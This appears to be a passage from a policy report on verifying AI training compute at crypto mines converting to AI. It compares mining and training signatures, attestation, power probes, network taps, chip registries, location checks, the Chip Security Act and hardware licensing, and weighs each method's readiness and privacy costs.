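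| What the GPU is doing | Earns Pearl coins | Memory in use | Traffic between GPUs | Weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying random matrices | Yes | Under 4 gigabytes | Almost none | No |
| Running a model that also mines | Yes, at a lower rate | At least the GPU's share of the model | Some, for large models | No |
| Training a model that also mines | Only after the planned upgrade | Several times the GPU's share of the model | Heavy in a large run | Yes |
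| Training a model without mining | No | Several times the GPU's share of the model | Heavy in a large run | Yes |

Basu's memory readings suggest that Pearl miners, at least with the present software, could easily pass the earlier test that fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. That test had seemed unsuitable for matrix-multiplication mining, which might need the space. An operator who insisted on having all of the memory would need to explain what it was for.

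Basu also found that mining used less than 30% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. He expects a language model answering questions to use 60–80%, but he didn't measure one. He also didn't consider training, which does more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Low bandwidth use therefore helps to distinguish mining from a chatbot, but it isn't good evidence that a GPU isn't training a model.

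An operator trying to hide training could imitate some of these signs. Pearl mining keeps the GPU's matrix units busy, as training does, so it is probably harder than hashing to distinguish from training. Somebody should test this before an overseer relies on a classifier to tell Pearl mining from training.

### Coins that pay for answers

Pearl pays miners for matrix multiplication and leaves them to find a use for the result. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a coin that would pay only for answering users' questions.

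In this design, users send questions to a common pool, and every miner holds the same public model. A miner picks questions at random and runs the model on each, using random numbers that depend partly on the previous answer, so the miner can't prepare answers in advance or rearrange them to find a winning combination. The miner wins if a hash of the encrypted answers falls below a target, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof with each encrypted answer. The proof lets others confirm that the model produced the answer without seeing the question or the answer.

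These coins would give an overseer more information than Pearl's, because each accepted answer would show that somebody ran a known model with unchanged weights. But the proofs would cover only the work submitted to the network, not the GPUs' other work. A customer could also buy many answers and use them to train another model, and the miner would have no way of knowing.

The design is a long way from practical use. Wong and colleagues simulated it with four miners on a single computer, using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It produced a new batch of transactions every 299 seconds on average, against a target of 300. They estimate that less than 1% of the work is wasted, but they count producing the proofs as useful. They cite a system that takes 73.9 seconds on an A100 to answer a question with a model of 125 million weights and prove the answer. Running a model that small normally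 takes a tiny fraction of that time, so most of the work they count as useful would be proving. Miners would also duplicate one another's answers. In simulations with a new batch due every five minutes, this wasted about 40% of the work with two questions per miner and less than 2% with a hundred per miner.

Wong and colleagues also list earlier proposals in which mining consists of training a model. If one of those became popular, an operator who told an inspector that a site was only mining this way would be confirming that it trains models.

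### Regulating the change in weights

These coins make an exemption for "mining" dangerous. An operator could truthfully say that a GPU was mining while it ran a model and, after Pearl's upgrade, while it trained one. A regulator could instead leave mining out of the definition and ask whether a computation helps to change a model's weights. That test would cover a training run that also earns coins but exclude mining that only multiplies random matrices.

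Existing laws already come close to this by counting training compute. They would need to add that training compute counts whether or not it earns coins. An auditor would then subtract mining hours from a site's total only if the operator had shown, for example with seeds or a memory test, that the work couldn't have been training. Proof of coins earned would not be enough. The burden would fall mostly on the owners of large GPU halls and would not affect Bitcoin miners who use ASICs.

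A rule that identifies training by changes to a model's weights has to cover some GPUs that don't update them, such as those generating attempts for reinforcement learning. A developer could also calculate the weight changes at one site and apply them at another, so that no weights changed at the first. The rule should therefore use weight changes to determine whether a training run took place, then count all the computing that contributed to them, wherever it happened. It would still need a compute threshold to exclude small adjustments to existing models.

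The drawback is that detecting a weight update takes good readings from inside the building, while anyone can look up a coin payout. Payouts would still help in deciding where to send inspectors, such as to a large hall that suddenly started earning Pearl or one whose earnings fell well below the rate for its hardware.

California's SB 27, which would limit research to a share of a company's total computing, needs a different adjustment. Leaving all mining out of the total, as suggested earlier, would also leave out any customer's inference that earned coins. The drafters could instead exclude only multiplication whose result nobody uses, which for now means random matrices. A developer could still inflate the total by running a real model on questions nobody had asked, so an auditor would want to see the customers' orders as well.

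## Making the readings trustworthy and keeping track of chips

An auditor who asks for seeds, job logs or power readings also has to consider who could have altered them. A tenant who rents GPUs controls its own programs, but not the underlying operating system, the network or the building, so the company running the machines can check on it. When an operator trains a model on its own GPUs, no other company is placed to check on it in this way. Rahman and Tajdari treat tenants and operators as separate threats because an operator controls all the software, and could invent readings or replay ones it recorded while the GPUs really were mining.

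At a converted mine, the contracts may not show who controls the readings. CoreWeave is a tenant at Core Scientific's sites, but it controls the readings from its GPUs. An overseer can compare those with independent readings from the landlord's electricity meters. A company such as IREN, which owns both the building and the GPUs, controls both sets of readings.

### What a trustworthy reading needs

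Rahman and Tajdari name three requirements for trusting an operator's readings. The monitoring program must take each number from a part of the chip the operator can't alter. The chip must sign each report with a secret key held in hardware, so that nobody can change it on the way to the overseer. The machine must also check at start-up that it is running the approved monitoring program, since an altered one could label every job as mining.

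The signed report also has to be fresh. Otherwise an operator could save a month of genuine mining readings in April and submit them in May. The overseer usually prevents this by sending a random number that the chip must include in the signed report.

An outside meter gives a partial check even without these protections. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug for 49 workloads. An overseer could do the same for a whole hall by adding up the GPUs' reported power, allowing for other equipment, and comparing the total with a sealed meter's reading. An operator who played back old mining readings might match the monthly total, but would find it much harder to match every rise and fall in power use.

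These protections cover only the chips that are monitored. An operator could leave a cabinet of GPUs out of the monitoring system, so the overseer also needs to know how many chips there should be.

### Signed statements from the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own state or activity. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, and at start-up each piece of software checks the next before running it. The overseer sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it in a signed message with a fingerprint of the software. The overseer checks the signature with the matching public key.

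Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already has the fused key, the verified start-up and the signed reports. They are part of a feature called confidential computing, which protects customers' code and data from others with access to the same machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure meter so that the signed reports could also include how much computing the chip had done.

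At a mixed site, a signed operation count wouldn't distinguish training from Pearl mining, because both multiply matrices. A signed fingerprint of the program would be more useful. Many mining programs are public, so an honest miner has little to lose by revealing which one is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if non-AI work isn't sensitive, the overseer can use simpler checks that don't protect secrecy.

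Mining also avoids one of the main limits of confidential computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Large training runs need that support but mining does not, because each mining GPU works alone. Attestation might therefore be able to confirm an operator's claim that a GPU is mining before it can confirm a claim about training.

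Chip security is the main weakness. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student with a laptop who broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for confidential computing and verified start-up. Ansari adds that the H100's features don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack, and an operator can open its own machines at any time.

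Using the existing features would require little new equipment, but it would need cooperation from both the chipmaker and the operator. Fixing a flaw in the chip could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the 40,000 in the inspector's building would cost $1.2 billion.

### Instruments outside the chip

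An overseer can avoid relying on the chip by bringing its own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their power probe for this purpose, and it works without the chipmaker's help. But the overseer needs access to the machines and would probably have to monitor them on site continuously. Baker and colleagues think precise measurement could require one sensor per chip. That would mean 40,000 sensors for the building, or 5,000 if each covered a server with eight GPUs, though the readings would be somewhat less accurate.

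The measurements are most useful alongside declarations. Suppose a developer rents all 40,000 H100s for 60 days, or 57.6 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe estimates how much of that time the run explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per hour × share of top speed reached).

The overseer should assume that the run was efficient, because a developer could otherwise claim that it was slow and hide another job in the extra chip-hours. At 40% of top speed, the run accounts for about 21 million chip-hours. The developer would have to explain the other 36.5 million, for example as mining, inference or idle time.

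The assumption can also make an honest developer look suspicious. If the run really reached only 34% of top speed, it took nearly 25 million chip-hours, and the developer could not account for almost 4 million of them. Those hours would be enough for a hidden run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the European threshold. The method is therefore much better at ruling out a second frontier run than a smaller one.

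Network taps record a sample of the data passing between machines, which the overseer compares with the declared job. For GPUs that are supposed to be mining, the overseer may be able to count the traffic without reading it, because mining produces almost none and a count would expose a large training run. Checking an AI job in detail is harder because the tap needs unencrypted data or the decryption key, and taps between servers miss what the chips inside each server exchange. Baker and colleagues say that covering all traffic would require changes to networking hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips.

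The overseer can also repeat part of the work. For a training run, it can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. To protect the model, Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small "trusted cluster" whose security both sides control.

Suppose the records divide the training run into 20,000 equal pieces, and one in twenty is false. If the overseer repeats 100 random pieces, the chance of missing every false one is

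0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The check would use 0.5% of the original compute, so 200 H100s could check a run on 40,000 H100s in the time the run took.

Random checks work badly against a developer who joins genuine records from different runs, because only the few joins are false. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend running tests that take little compute on every piece. Floating-point rounding can also make honest results differ slightly. The researchers who proposed these methods have tested them in only a few experiments, and a developer might still design data or code to fool them.

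Mining needs no such repetition, because anyone can check a winning hash almost instantly, though not which building it came from.

### A second processor in a sealed box

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which combine outside monitoring with close monitoring of the chip. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed box with a simpler "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train". Processors in different boxes could combine their records without revealing the model or the exact compute total. If anyone opened a box, the box would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

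At a mixed site, this design could in principle show whether a computation contributed to changing a model's weights, even if the same multiplications earned Pearl coins. Coin payments can't show this. But somebody would first have to write software that reliably recognises weight changes, including in code designed to hide them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Ansari notes that nobody has published how passing all the data through a second processor affects speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofits and firmware changes as well as new chips. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. That seems more realistic for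 a mine converting now, though the operator, the server maker and probably the chipmaker would have to cooperate.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from the factory to its destruction. If an operator hid H100s in a supposed ASIC hall, as in the earlier compute estimate, the records of the declared GPUs would not reveal them, but a registry would, unless the operator had smuggled the chips or bought them under another name.

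Inspectors could test the registry by checking a random sample of its entries against the cabinets. If 1% of the building's registered GPUs had disappeared, checking 300 entries would leave about a 5% chance of finding none missing, and checking 500 would leave less than 1%. Inspectors would also have to look for unregistered chips, which a sample from the registry can't reveal.

Ansari thinks registries could be ready soon, since few factories make advanced chips. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. Miners also buy and sell many second-hand cards, and tracking every one would be a lot of work for little benefit. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of small quantities might be exempt.

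Location checks could keep a registry up to date between visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip's response reaches a server in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of that server, and responses to several servers narrow the area. Internet traffic travels more slowly and less directly than light, so researchers use measurements of normal delays to estimate the true distance. A slow response proves little, because a busy network can delay the response from a chip that hasn't moved.

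Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years. The chipmaker would have to provide the software, and the operator would have to let the chips respond to the servers, which is awkward for clusters kept off the internet for security. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to respond from a different device at the approved location.

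Location checks could show that GPUs registered in Texas had moved to a crypto mine in Sweden, but not which hall they were in or whether they were mining. The checks would help most against training spread over many undeclared sites, where the overseer must first find the chips.

### American bills and Nvidia's tools

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows tracking through inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Only the last would need new technical work, so the law's effect would depend heavily on which method officials accepted.

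The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account fits the research on location checks, but even if Nvidia agrees that the checks are technically possible, it may not agree that they would withstand a determined smuggler.

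*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. By 8 December the House's version included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the sudden support to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive and doubts about the company's compliance with export law.

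The act deals with where chips are, not what they do, so an exported GPU could switch from mining to training without breaking it.

Nvidia already has monitoring software for owners of many GPUs. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions one product, Fleet Intelligence, which owners install by choice. O'Gara and colleagues describe other Nvidia tools that show operators how the machines in a cluster connect. A cooperative operator could share these readings with an overseer at little cost. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could simply make the tools compulsory, because an operator might find cheap ways to tamper with them and because data centres use equipment from many suppliers.

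### Inspectors, employees and the six layers

Inspectors can already check what software can't, such as whether a cabinet contains ASICs. They can also make cheating between visits harder. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that show signs of tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms. A mine's conversion is a good time for such visits because the builders are already opening up the halls.

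If an operator claims that a GPU hall is used for mining, an inspector could also seal its fast network ports, which are needed for large-scale training but not for mining. This would cost very little, but inspectors would have to return to check the seals.

Baker and colleagues combine methods like these in six layers, based on a review of the literature and 18 expert interviews:

- security features in the chips
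- network taps
- sensors for power and other physical signs, combined with repeating parts of the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence work.

Each layer must confirm that declared work happened as described, that the models and data meet the rules, that known sites did no other large-scale AI work, and that nobody has a hidden site. In a complete system, each layer could detect a violation without the others. The layers also support one another, because an operator who tampers with sensors needs engineers to help, and one of them might report it.

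The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest sending many employees on regular visits of equal length to the overseer's office, so that the employer can't tell who made a report. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

At a converted mine, few people may know about a training run. The mine's technicians would notice new cooling pipes and network cables, but they might know nothing about the code run by the developer renting the site, whose staff could be in another country. An overseer would therefore need to reach employees at both companies. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a training run.

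They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems. Their standard is demanding because their scenario allows chip designers, operators and governments to work together against the overseer. An ordinary regulator checking a commercial mine could get useful evidence from much weaker tools.

### What an overseer could use now

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware and found eight ready to use, at least in a simple form. They are mostly administrative: billing records, basic workload classification, power monitoring, trade data, inspections, denial of cloud access, export controls and reporting rules. Of the six methods for verifying a claim, only physical inspection is ready.

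The table applies these findings to a mixed site. The readiness ratings come from Ansari, except those for probes and taps, which are based on Gargiulo and Kulp and on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Who must cooperate | Main cost or obstacle | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Operator | Inspectors' time | Now |
| Separate power meters | Operator or landlord | Fitting and sealing meters | Now, for coarse checks |
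| Chip registry | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | Tracing chips already sold | Near term |
| Location checks | Chipmaker and operator | Chips must be able to answer | Near term |
| Attestation using existing features | Chipmaker and operator | Weak against physical attack | Near term |
| Fast power probes | Operator | Constant access to machines | Tested on one GPU |
| Network taps | Operator and network suppliers | New hardware for full coverage | Needs research |
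| Repeating samples of training | Developer and operator | A trusted cluster | Needs research |
| FlexHEGs | Chipmakers and operators | Years of development | Needs research |

Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By then, many of today's mines will have finished converting and filled their halls with chips that lack the mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues therefore highly value methods that work with existing chips.

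How strong the protection must be depends on the operator. Ansari argues that the protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and leave evidence when a government cheats. A government might break into one chip in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be very difficult. Tampering with the design before the factory makes the chips would be easier, and a visit to the finished site might not reveal it.

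### Keeping spare capacity busy

An overseer can also limit hidden work by assigning other tasks to spare hardware. Cryptographers have applied this idea to the memory of small devices since about 2010, using tests much like the H100 memory test described earlier.

Processing power is harder to fill because the task has to run continuously. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, keeping 60 megawatts of GPUs busy would cost about $86,000 a day in electricity. If the GPUs are supposed to be idle, it is far cheaper to switch them off and read a sealed meter.

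A miner wouldn't face this extra burden, because mining at the full known rate leaves a GPU little capacity for training, unless the mining is itself AI work. The overseer would still have to make sure the hall wasn't passing the mining to machines elsewhere, perhaps by controlling its network connection during a test.

### Chips that restrict what they run

Some proposals would make chips slow down or refuse a forbidden job instead of only reporting it. The closest precedent is a restriction on crypto mining. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter meant to halve its Ethereum mining speed. The company wanted to leave more cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Miners gradually defeated the limiter, and by May 2022 they could mine at full speed on cards that had it.

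Nvidia had an easier task than an AI regulator would. It had to recognise one well-known calculation, whereas training takes many forms and shares most of its arithmetic with inference. Miners were also willing to attack the limiter for a few dollars a day per card, and a developer hiding a frontier model would have much more to gain. But nobody inspected the miners' homes, while an operator who removed a limiter in a data centre would have to hide the change from inspectors and employees.

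A newer paper, *Differential Architecture*, written for a 2026 computer architecture conference, proposes hardware that limits the performance of chosen applications. Rahman and Tajdari suggest using it with their classifier, so that the hardware would automatically slow any job that broke the rules. This would make the classifier's mistakes more harmful, because an automatic limit would slow an innocent customer's work immediately, while an overseer who gets a false alarm can ask to see the job log first.

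O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, which limits a chip's use without having to identify the job it is running. The chip carries a meter, and each signed licence allows a set amount of use on that chip. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. In one version that Ansari describes, the chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance.

The effect on miners would depend heavily on what the meter counts. A licence based on clock cycles would run out during mining as well as training. One based on data sent between chips would run out quickly during a large training run but hardly affect miners. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Miners could accept such a limit with very little disruption, but developers are getting better at training with slow connections, so the limit may become less effective.

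### Objections from owners and miners

Companies worry that monitoring would reveal their models, customers or methods. Signed summaries and trusted clusters reduce that risk by giving the overseer a result instead of the underlying data. Some risk remains, because a power trace or a customer's total compute could still interest a competitor. Ansari accepts that perfect privacy and perfect verification are in tension. Baker and colleagues would let the monitored company inspect and limit what leaves the site.

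New monitoring equipment could also give attackers a way in. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides can examine, with no internet connection where possible. Passive meters are safer in this respect than anything that can switch a chip off, because if a government could disable chips remotely, someone with a stolen key might be able to do the same.

State surveillance is harder to address with engineering. Petrie and colleagues reply that verification without enforcement gives governments no new coercive power, and that any rule the chips enforce could require approval from several countries. Requiring that approval would help, but the claim about coercive power is too optimistic. Cheap automatic monitoring would let governments watch many more data centres than they can now, and an oppressive government could use the results to decide whom to punish. Limiting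 the system to very large clusters, as Baker and colleagues propose, protects ordinary users better.

That limit would also help small miners. A miner with 100 GPUs who clears 80 cents a day on each makes about $29,000 a year, and a few days of inspections could cost much of that if the miner had to pay for them. Yet such a business could fall under the draft treaty, which has a threshold of 16 H100s, if it used data-centre chips.

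Bitcoin miners should have the lightest duties, since an inspector can confirm that a hall contains ASICs and then needs to return only occasionally to check that nobody has replaced them. For large GPU mines, an overseer could offer a choice between full monitoring and simpler conditions: no fast network, a public mining program and, where the coin allows it, regular memory tests. Most honest miners would probably choose the simpler conditions.
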